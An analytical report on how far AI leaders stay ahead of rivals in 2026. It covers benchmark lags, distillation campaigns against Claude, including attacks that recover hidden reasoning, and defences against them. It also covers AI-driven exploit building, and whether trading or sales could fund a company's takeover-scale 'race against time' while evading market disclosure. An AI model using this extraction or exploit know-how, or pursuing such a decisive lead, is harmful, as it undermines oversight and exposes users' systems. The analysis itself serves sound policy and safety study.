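| OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 5 February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 days |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 19 February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro | 14 days |

The median lag is 23 days. Few people would have placed Meta among the leaders in spring 2026, but in April it released a model that scored 155.1, a level Anthropic had passed 62 days earlier.

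These gaps are imprecise because the margins of error for neighbouring models overlap almost completely, so some changes of leader may be noise. The table also includes only leads that ended. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March with a score of 157.7, and new models from Anthropic and Google in April and May scored below it, so that lead lasted longer than most of those in the table.

The race was still close in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led one test of command-line work with 87.3%, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 85.0%, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI also took about six weeks to match Claude Mythos at finding security flaws. Judging by released models, a company that needs to be ahead of every competitor can therefore expect a lead of weeks, perhaps a few months. Delays before release might cancel out among laboratories with similar release schedules, but a single company that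 stopped releasing models could build a lead that none of these tests would detect.

### Did the gaps widen in late 2026?

Measured in months, AI followers probably do not trail by much. In Raschka's tracker, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in early November. On 3 December, the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on his index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Dborin had forecast in *Prediction* that an open model at the frontier would be released that day.

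The gap in hacking is harder to judge. AISI found that open models trailed by four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months in 2025. Epoch AI measured a gap of six to seven months in October, which would suggest that the gap had partly widened again, but the two organisations used different tests. AISI had also cautioned that its result didn't show whether open models could repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April.

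The longer-term trend depends on who is measuring. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports a similar pattern in Mozilla's figures, with the gap falling from 8.0 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then rising to 3.3 in mid-2026.

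Mozilla's task-length data, by contrast, suggest that open models are catching up. The length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up around August 2027. I put little weight on that extrapolation, given what happened to Dborin's date.

The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same, as with Kokotajlo's two accelerating cars. When Kimi K3 appeared in July, the blogger thezvi estimated in *On Kimi K3* that it was at least four months behind the leaders, and probably six. That lag was shorter than before, but he added that "the months are denser now" because the leaders were improving faster. A wider gap in ability would help a leader whose plan depends on being much better than its rivals, but not one whose plan simply takes a long time.

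### Abilities that the tests leave out

A six-month lag means the leader can do things its follower can't, but not necessarily things that would win money, allies or hardware. None of CAISI's five fields covers persuasion, negotiation, trading or running a factory. GPT-5.5's large advantage on CAISI's private programming test came from translating software tools between programming languages. Customers might pay for that, but it is unlikely to win military allies.

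Some tests more closely resemble real-world tasks. Epoch AI tested models' visual and spatial reasoning with photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open models about seven months behind. This has some bearing on building robots, but understanding a photograph of furniture is far from being able to assemble it, and even further from being able to equip a factory. AISI's simulated networks are closer to real hacking, but they have no defenders trying to remove the attacker.

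Commercial success doesn't closely follow test scores either. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, closed developers took 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025, when open models trailed by about three months on average, by Epoch AI's measure. Open models' much lower prices explain part of the revenue gap, but buyers evidently also valued something in the closed models that the three-month lag doesn't measure.

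Policymakers haven't settled how large the AI lead needs to be. When Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?", nobody had a clear answer. Most seemed to want the lead to be as large as possible.

For a follower trying to block the leader, having a capable enough model may matter more than how far it trails. RedMonk takes the leading closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for practical usefulness, and thinks open models reached it between April and July 2026. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, which is six to seven months behind at hacking, could use security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. A rival with that model could try the same against any software whose fixes become public before users install them,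 including software the leader depends on.

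## How followers catch up and how leaders try to stop them

Chinese developers would probably be about twice as far behind the leading American ones if they had to discover everything for themselves. According to an estimate in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, they are now six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind without help from American progress. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, compares them to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. They get some of this help by watching what American companies sell, and some by breaking those companies' rules or the law.

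### Replication after a public demonstration

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. But it hid most of the model's reasoning from users and did not publish its training method in detail. DeepSeek released its R1 model 130 days later, and it did about as well at mathematics and programming. Many people concluded that China had caught up, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

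DeepSeek could learn from o1 that the method worked and roughly how large the gains would be. It still had to find its own training procedure, collect problems with answers a computer could check, and supply the chips. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of copying its models' outputs, so R1 may not be a pure case of replication.

Demonstrations also influence what followers work on. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, a person familiar with DeepSeek says the company would probably be working on self-driving cars by now if OpenAI hadn't launched ChatGPT.

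Getting the full benefit of a demonstrated idea may take much longer than four months. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from the same reasoning training that had sped up OpenAI's models, though most people credit AI agents that help with research. If the blogger is right, even a rich American competitor needed a year to get the same boost from an idea that OpenAI had demonstrated publicly.

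### Distillation

Distillation gives a follower much more than the knowledge that something is possible. The follower sends a leading model large numbers of prompts, collects the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. The follower can also use the leading model to grade its own model's work or to write training problems for it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes distillation campaigns by three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of these exchanges, mainly on programming and the use of software tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. By September Anthropic had counted more than 180 million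 messages from five Chinese firms in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

These answers are valuable because they are expensive to produce from scratch. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related methods, up from 5% in early 2024. A model learning this way has to find good approaches by trial and error, whereas a follower can train its model directly on answers that already use them. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, which raised the small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%.

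In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) explains that distillation lets a developer speed up or skip some stages of training but can't copy a model wholesale. Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board. Distillers also don't get the systems that produced the answers, which they would need to go further than the leader. Zhang Yiming, the founder of the Chinese internet company ByteDance, gave this as a reason for banning distillation there in July 2026, although he may also have wanted to avoid trouble with the White House. He accepted that ByteDance would fall behind in the meantime. But a rival doesn't need to overtake the leader if it only wants to stop the leader from taking control of something.

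The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories should be 13 months ahead of the Chinese ones because they have about 16 times as much compute. It also estimates, from experiments like DeepSeek's, that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months. The 13-month figure assumes that a year of progress is worth about 13 times as much compute. If a year were worth 30 times as much, the extra compute would put the American laboratories only ten months ahead, and copying of every kind would account for three or four months of catching up rather than six or seven.

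Toner is more cautious and thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. Sokhansanj (2026) argues in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* that policymakers should find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything. In Gan's simulations, all forms of copying together account for 61% of the initial progress of a follower with about that large a compute shortfall.

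### Hiding the reasoning

A model's step-by-step reasoning is better training material than its answers alone, so Anthropic and OpenAI hide it. In August 2026 they discovered that Chinese firms could get at it anyway. By October Anthropic had new defences, and its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that they cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic controls how reasoning data moves between accounts, runs a two-stage filter that looks for extraction attempts, and bans or limits persistent offenders. It also charges them for the queries it blocks.

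OpenAI tested how often automated attacks on its own models could recover hidden reasoning from an earlier prompt. The success rate fell from 54.0% against GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*.

These are large reductions in what distillers can take, but nobody has measured how much they slow followers down. A 99% cut to 180 million messages in five months would leave 360,000 a month, enough for the five firms together to collect 800,000 examples, as many as DeepSeek used in its experiment, in a little over two months. This estimate assumes that messages would fall by the same percentage as hidden reasoning. A frontier model also needs far more examples than a small one.

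OpenAI's own research also suggests that seeing a model's hidden reasoning helps copiers less than the effort to protect it implies. OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained two copies of one student model on a stronger model's programming and security work. One copy saw the exact reasoning, and the other saw only what a customer sees, including summaries of the reasoning. The copy with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further training, it was ahead only when it could use the most compute OpenAI tested, and the other copy did better with less compute. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit the spread of hacking ability.

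A model's programming ability is especially hard to protect. When Claude edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer sees each action. A distiller can train on those actions and check the resulting code automatically. ChinaTalk reports that resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and that some sell their users' conversations as training data. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, an answer and a short summary. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its defences, and RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone probably won't remove the incentive to try.

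### Open weights, departing staff and theft

A developer that publishes its model's weights hands over all of the model's abilities at once. Recipients can run and modify the model, but they don't get the training data or experience needed to build the next one. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) notes that Chinese developers also often publish papers on their methods, which the leading American laboratories now rarely do. This makes it easier for the leaders to learn from the followers' discoveries than the reverse.

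Open-weight releases mostly spread abilities from followers to everyone else, because the leaders keep their best models closed. Anthropic says that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, extracted hacking abilities from American models while developing GLM-5.3, which it later released with open weights. If that is right, Z.ai gave the public unsupervised access to abilities that American companies sold under supervision.

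Staff who leave a lab can take its training secrets with them without copying any files. Toner observes that such a secret may be only a sentence long, and that researchers often bring these secrets to new employers and sometimes to other countries. The former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic in 2021 had experience building OpenAI's models, but they still had to raise money, find chips and train their own model, and they needed about three years to match OpenAI's best.

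Stolen weights would be worth far more to a follower. They would give a thief the finished model without the research team, the months of work or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training it. Toner puts the file at several terabytes, which makes it awkward to smuggle out but not impossible. None of the thefts she lists involved a leading model's weights:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took details of how it develops its technology.
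- Linwei Ding took large amounts of confidential material from Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about AI chips. A court convicted him in January 2026.
- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to American laboratories.

Stolen chip designs are of limited use without an advanced factory to make the chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC operates most of those factories. Stolen training data and methods are easier to use, but the thief still has to train a model.

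### Rented and smuggled chips

Followers need chips to test and use the ideas they have, though getting chips doesn't give them any of the leader's ideas. Second Thoughts says that many of China's AI data centres contain smuggled chips. Chinese developers also rent chips in other Asian countries, so they get the computing power without importing anything.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict Chinese companies' renting of advanced AI chips in foreign data centres. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Renting is easier to stop than smuggling, because a foreign data centre can end a rental contract at any time, whereas a smuggled chip keeps working in China.

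The rule is too recent to have had much effect on finished models, but earlier restrictions may already be slowing Chinese developers. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites reports that Zhipu has postponed releases for lack of chips, and that data centres in the region now have spare capacity. It says the lag could grow to nine months if the defences against distillation also work. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign chips. A developer's lag grows until its next release, so going from a release every six months to one every twelve would add three months to Moonshot's average lag, assuming each new model was as close to the frontier as before.

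Chinese chips can't easily replace American ones. Nvidia's Rubin chip can do about 25 times as many low-precision operations per second as the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei is about to release. But DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, which it can keep using whatever rules America sets on chip rentals.

### Claude Mythos and Project Glasswing

A developer can prevent distillation completely by not selling the model. Anthropic came close to this with Claude Mythos in April 2026. At first, only its own staff and a few customers could use the model. The company then gave access to the members of Project Glasswing, including Apple, Amazon Web Services, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in important software before anyone else had a comparable model.

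OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ended Mythos's head start in finding flaws after about six weeks. Chinese followers took longer. Epoch AI puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the leading models. If that lag is counted back from October, GLM-5.3 is roughly level with the best models of the spring, when Mythos appeared.

Defenders needed more time than that. Anthropic had said that protecting the world's computer systems might take years. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that in late August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks by AI. A patch also protects only the people who have installed it, as GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox showed.

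An attacker trying to break into computers would have had an advantage over the defenders, because they need only one unrepaired flaw in each target. Six weeks may be enough to find many such flaws, though access gained this way often doesn't last.

Anthropic's advantage lasted longer in programming than in hacking. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was roughly level with Opus 4.7, the Claude model then on sale, but only Anthropic's own engineers could use Mythos for general software work. Because Anthropic withheld Mythos, its engineers could use it for their research while customers and competitors could not.

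### Two laboratories break the same kind of lock

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both found them in recent months while testing unreleased models and promptly told the US government. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates, and they see no immediate threat to the public.

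If either company had kept quiet to exploit what it had found, the other would still have found weaknesses of its own before long and told the government, which could then have urged everyone to change their cryptography. The companies haven't said whether they found the same weaknesses, so each may have known something the other didn't, but neither could have relied on being the only company whose AI could find them.

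The discoveries may not have been fully independent. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used Mythos to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic could publish the attacks because neither threatened systems in use. Anyone who read the article learned that AI could do original work of this kind, much as DeepSeek had learned from o1 that long reasoning worked.

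A secret like this can remain useful after a rival discovers it, because nobody can repair the mathematics and users have to move to different algorithms. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems in several years but now aim for the first half of 2027. Many organisations will probably take longer, so an attacker who knew of a weakness could keep using it against slow movers for months after a rival found it too.

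The US government now helps decide who learns about these weaknesses and who may look for more. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026). The companies appear to be continuing, and argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

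### Ideas spread more easily than chips, up to a point

Export controls can protect a lead based on chips better than one based on ideas. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, adds that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

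A Chinese developer could manage a training run of that size. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly what a good 2023 chip achieves in practice, 30,000 of them would need about 96 days. A follower still lacks the chips for all the experiments that lead up to the run, and the knowledge of what to do during it.

Kaplan's comparison of OpenAI's models, reported in ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, shows how much training after pretraining can add to a model's capabilities. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins, and lower is better. The capability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

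| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss, while GPT-4.5 had a much better loss and scored 12 points less than o3. The gains from reinforcement learning are also the ones that distillers copy, since they show up in the model's answers.

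Reinforcement learning also uses a lot of compute, so the table doesn't show that ideas alone produced the gains. Data matters too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Followers can often buy last year's data cheaply, but the newest collections are expensive and may be private.

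Some ideas are also less useful to a follower with few chips. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that multiplies the efficiency of a small training run by 1.1 and that of a run 100,000 times larger by four. A follower with only enough chips for small runs would gain little from learning such a technique. It would also have trouble discovering the technique, because the benefit would look small in its experiments. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

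Kaplan's claim therefore applies most to ideas that followers can see in a product, read in a paper or hear from a new colleague. A leader can keep an idea to itself for longer if few people know how it works and only unreleased models use it. But even a hint can help competitors. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged in ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* that revealing how little compute the company's models need would put it at some disadvantage. Rivals now know that they can build models that good with fewer chips than they had thought.

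### Selling access or withholding it

A leader that needs money for bootstrapping can get it by selling access to its AI, but a distiller can pose as a customer. Turning away suspected distillers is fairly cheap. It might cost Anthropic about 5 to 7% of its revenue, according to the Hindustan Times. If Anthropic sold to nobody, it would lose nearly all of its revenue and still have to pay for its chips.

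Companies try to find a middle ground between selling a model widely and holding it back. In September OpenAI decided to sell its Astra model widely but to limit its most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors want to see fast-growing sales. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission.

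Delaying releases can preserve a lead over followers that depend on copying. ChinaTalk suggests that if American laboratories held each model back for six more months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to learn from. But a company that stops selling for three months can extend its lead by at most three months, and by that much only if the follower makes no progress of its own.

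A government could pay the company to delay a model's public release. *The Pentagon’s AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) proposes that the Pentagon put liaison staff in AI companies and get exclusive use of breakthrough models for a time before they are released to the public. The company would then have some income without exposing the model to distillers. It would also have to let the military use its best AI, and could hardly hide that AI's capabilities from the government.

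Withholding a model does much less against a competitor that makes its own discoveries. OpenAI matched Mythos at finding security flaws without needing access to it. If a company keeps a model off the market while a rival a few weeks behind sells one just as good, the rival gets the customers, and distillers can copy the rival's model instead.

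## Money: evidence from markets and AI company finances

A company that keeps its best model off the market loses sales, but it can still use the model to trade shares, currencies or anything else with a market price. Trading doesn't give customers access to the model, so rivals get no outputs to train their own models on. The other two ways to raise money, selling AI services and attracting investors, require the company to show people how good its AI is.

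A company hoping to outbuild everyone else in nine months, as in Forethought's "race against time", would need between $250 billion and $1 trillion to start with, far more than lobbying a government costs.

### What a trader would have to earn

Turning $10 billion into $1 trillion means multiplying it by 100. Doing that in nine months requires a return of about 67% a month (100^(1/9) ≈ 1.67), or about 2.5% every trading day. A larger starting sum or a longer lead lowers the required return.

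| Starting sum | Monthly growth to reach $1 trillion in 6 months | In 9 months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 115% | 67% | 29% |
| $100 billion | 47% | 29% | 14% |
| $200 billion | 31% | 20% | 9% |

The larger sums are realistic. OpenAI has $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to a source quoted in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before its stock market debut, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), and the debut raised another $81.3 billion. But both companies need most of that money for compute, so a failed bet could ruin them.

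Even the easiest of these targets would be extraordinary. Medallion, a fund run by Renaissance Technologies, has perhaps the best long-term trading record. It earned about 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. The trader with $10 billion would have to earn that return every month. In later years, Medallion paid out its profits to stay at around $10 billion, because its methods worked less well with larger sums.

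Large sums are harder to invest because a big order moves the price against whoever places it. Traders often estimate the effect with a rule of thumb:

price move = daily volatility × √(order size ÷ daily trading volume)

Suppose a share typically moves 2% in a day and investors trade $1 billion of it daily. A $10 million order then moves the price by 0.2%, and a $250 million order moves it by 1%. If an AI correctly predicts that the share will rise by 1%, and pays the price move on its whole order, it earns the most by buying about $111 million worth, for a profit of about $370,000. Buying $250 million worth would eliminate the profit, so even an extra $1 trillion in capital would not let the AI earn more from this trade.

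In the ninth month, the trader who began with $10 billion must turn $600 billion into $1 trillion. That requires a profit of about $19 billion every trading day, or about 51,000 trades a day like this one, and American exchanges list only a few thousand companies. By the same rule, an AI that foresaw a 2% rise could earn eight times as much from each trade, but it would still need more than 6,000 trades a day. Currencies and government bonds trade in far larger amounts than any share, though their prices usually move less.

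An AI developer has the unusual advantage of knowing its own results first. Anyone who had foreseen Nvidia's fall after DeepSeek released R1 could have made a fortune by betting against the chipmaker's stock. On 4 December 2026 Nvidia fell 8% and the data centre company CoreWeave fell 12%, partly because of a report about OpenAI's sales, according to Forlini. But such days are rare, and the developer needs someone to take the other side of its bet.

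Brokers and exchanges would also notice. American law requires anyone who buys more than 5% of a listed company to disclose it within five business days, and large investment managers must list their American shareholdings every quarter. Futures exchanges limit the size of positions, and brokers can demand more collateral. A trader whose money grew 67% a month would have more than four times the starting amount after three months, which would attract imitators and investigators. Trading is therefore secret at first but hard to hide on the scale that matters here.

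### When a small lead pays

Two lines of research on financial markets reach opposite answers on whether competition destroys a trader's advantage.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff studied 97 signals that academics had found to predict which shares would do well. Returns from trading on a signal were 26% lower than in the original study after that study's data ended but before it was published, and 58% lower after publication. A return of 10% a year would therefore fall to 7.4% and then to 4.2%. Up to 26 points of the 58% decline could come from signals that had looked good by chance. McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 points to investors who read the research and traded on it.

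Returns fell most for the most profitable signals. They held up better in shares that are risky and hard to trade, where a large investor can't invest much.

If an AI leader finds a new pattern in share prices and a rival's AI then finds it too, the leader's returns fall much as they would if the pattern were published. The rival's AI only has to be good enough to find the pattern, even if it is worse than the leader's. With rivals six months behind, the leader might get about six months of good returns from each discovery, although human traders could shorten that by finding the pattern sooner.

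In high-speed trading, by contrast, traders had to be faster every year to win, but the profit from winning did not shrink. A futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and a fund that holds the same shares should rise and fall together. When the futures price rises, the fund's price takes a moment to follow, and whoever buys the fund in that moment makes a nearly certain profit. Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, measured how long these opportunities lasted. The median fell from 97 thousandths of a second in 2005 to 7 thousandths in 2011, according to a summary by the Richmond Fed, but the profit from each opportunity stayed the same.

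*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) studied trading races using messages between trading firms and the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data record only successful trades, but these messages include failed attempts, so they also show who lost. The data covered 43 trading days in 2015 and 2.2 billion messages, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*. Races happened about once a minute in the shares of each of Britain's 100 largest listed companies, and most often lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of the wins and losses.

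The winner of a race like this takes the whole prize, so a lead of a millionth of a second can be worth as much as a lead of a full second. Another race follows a minute later, so a slight advantage can keep earning money for as long as it lasts, even if rivals are close behind. A slight advantage in trading on a pattern in share prices earns much less, because the runner-up's trades also push prices to where they should be.

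AI could make money in trading by reacting to news first or by finding lasting patterns in data, and a small lead is more useful for reacting to news. If a court publishes a 200-page ruling and the best AI is first to work out which company has won, its owner can trade before anyone else. A lead of a few weeks in AI might be enough to win most such races. If the profit comes from patterns that stay in the data for months, slightly weaker AI will find many of them too.

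However, the known races are too small to fund a takeover. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that they are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets. A leader that won every one for nine months would make $3.75 billion. It would also have to beat specialised firms in races that end long before a large AI model could read anything. Nobody has measured how much traders could earn by understanding news slightly sooner, but it could be a good deal more.

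Regulators can also remove the reward for being slightly faster. Budish and colleagues urged the regulator of American futures markets to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, for example one every tenth of a second. Everyone whose order arrived before the auction would compete on price, so being a thousandth of a second faster would rarely matter. But an AI that understood the news minutes before others would keep most of its advantage.

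### AI models with trading accounts

Testing an AI trader on past prices is difficult because its training data may include them. A model asked in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020 has already been trained on information about the crash (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). Many researchers therefore let models trade on live markets, where no one knows future prices. Live tests are slow, so most cover only a short period.

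In autumn 2025, the research lab nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrencies in a contest called Alpha Arena. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists the final balances.

| Model | Final balance |
|---|---|
| Qwen3 Max | $12,231 |
| DeepSeek | $10,489 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 |
| Grok | $4,208 |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 |

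Together the models lost about 30% of their money. GPT-5, which then had the highest score on Epoch AI's index, came last. Both models that made money were Chinese.

In a second contest soon afterwards, however, a new version of Grok gained 12% on average over two weeks and made money in all four competitions (ForkLog, 2025). If it kept that up, it would grow by about 28% a month, close to the monthly growth a company with $100 billion would need for nine months. But two weeks with a small account is weak evidence of how it would do over nine months with a huge one, and the earlier Grok had come fifth out of six.

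Other live tests also found little connection between general ability and trading profits. *AI-Trader* (2025) tested six models on American shares, Chinese shares and cryptocurrencies, and had them find market information themselves. Most had poor returns and managed risk badly. *When Agents Trade* (2025) compared four designs of trading agent on live markets and found that the design affected results more than the choice of model. A rival with a weaker model but better trading software might therefore do as well as the leader.

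In HKU Business School's *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader?*, ten models traded currencies for six weeks. Qwen, Kimi and Seed, all from Chinese developers, did best. GPT roughly broke even, and Claude had one of the larger losses. With ten models trading for only six weeks, some would have come out well ahead by luck.

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tried to separate luck from skill by testing six models on past markets, taking more care than usual to stop them from using what they remembered. The models traded American shares through a rally, a bear market and a crash, and saw each headline only after the minute it was published. They traded each period both with and without the companies' names. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random starting point finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so a contest with one run per model can easily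 produce the wrong winner.

In 91 runs, Wang found no statistically significant alpha, the return left after subtracting what the trader earned by holding the market or a common style of share. Those holdings explained a median of 78% of the return. The models did no better than random picks from the same industries. They bought companies with good news but earned as much when Wang removed the headlines. This weakens the case that an AI leader would make money by understanding the news first.

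These results are good evidence that general-purpose models didn't beat the market in 2025 and 2026 when people just asked them to trade. They are weaker evidence about what a leading AI company could do, because it could train a model specially for trading, buy private data and run thousands of copies. A firm with a profitable AI trader also has good reason to keep it secret. Wang found that the models followed rules reliably. Adding one rule about holding cash cut the share of money that a GPT-based trader kept in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. Such a model could already be useful to a firm that has a good strategy.

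### Selling AI services

AI companies have made far more money from sales than any AI trader is known to have made from trading. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025 (Daily Sabah, *Anthropic's IPO*, 2026). It reached $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026 (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026), with about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.6 billion in the second and $16.9 billion in the third.

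Revenue therefore grew by about 35% a month between the first and second quarters, and by 13% a month between the second and third. The faster rate is about half what the trader with $10 billion would need. If the slower rate continued, Anthropic would take in about $115 billion over the following nine months.

Most of the $115 billion in sales would go on costs, mainly compute. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and free cash flow (the money left after operating costs and investment) of about $3.45 billion, by Tully's calculation. At the same ratio, $115 billion of sales would leave about $24 billion. Anthropic could do a lot of building or lobbying with that, but accumulating $1 trillion at that rate would take decades.

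OpenAI's sales show how quickly growth can stop. It began 2026 with annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a year) of a little over $20 billion. The company grew by 50% between the second and third quarters, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026). At the end of November, annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and 20% below OpenAI's plan. OpenAI insiders partly blame the poor reception of GPT-6.2. One early tester recommended Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 over it for programming.

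A good rival can win over customers within weeks. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November at a price 25% below that of Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Zonebourse's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that Google's share of what OpenRouter's users spent on the two companies' models rose within a month from about a quarter to more than half, though it stayed above half for only one day. Large companies switch more slowly. The article cites an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic still gets 55% of their spending on access to AI models, against 9% for Google.

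Software developers change models especially fast. Vercel, which routes its customers' requests to many models, finds that a typical model's use peaks within four weeks of release and has a half-life of about six weeks, according to TechRadar's *Teams are moving to new models* (2026). At that rate, use would fall to about 5% of its peak after six months. A company that stopped releasing models to concentrate on bootstrapping could lose much of its income from developers before it finished the project.

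However, customers often move to the same company's next model. Anthropic's existing customers were spending about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). A developer that keeps improving its models can therefore keep its customers, even though each model sells for only a few months.

### Cheap models and expensive ones

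Open-weight models put pressure on prices because any hosting company can sell access to them. The pressure grew quickly in 2026, at least among Vercel's customers. The table combines figures from Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), Vercel's report on July, and Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*. Developers charge by the token, a fragment of text that is often part of a word. The last column is derived from the other two.

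| Month in 2026 | Open-weight share of tokens | Open-weight share of spending | Average price of a closed model's tokens, compared with an open one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 29% | under 4% | about 10 times or more |
| July | 36% | nearly 9% | about 6 times |
| September | 71% | about 23% | about 8 times |

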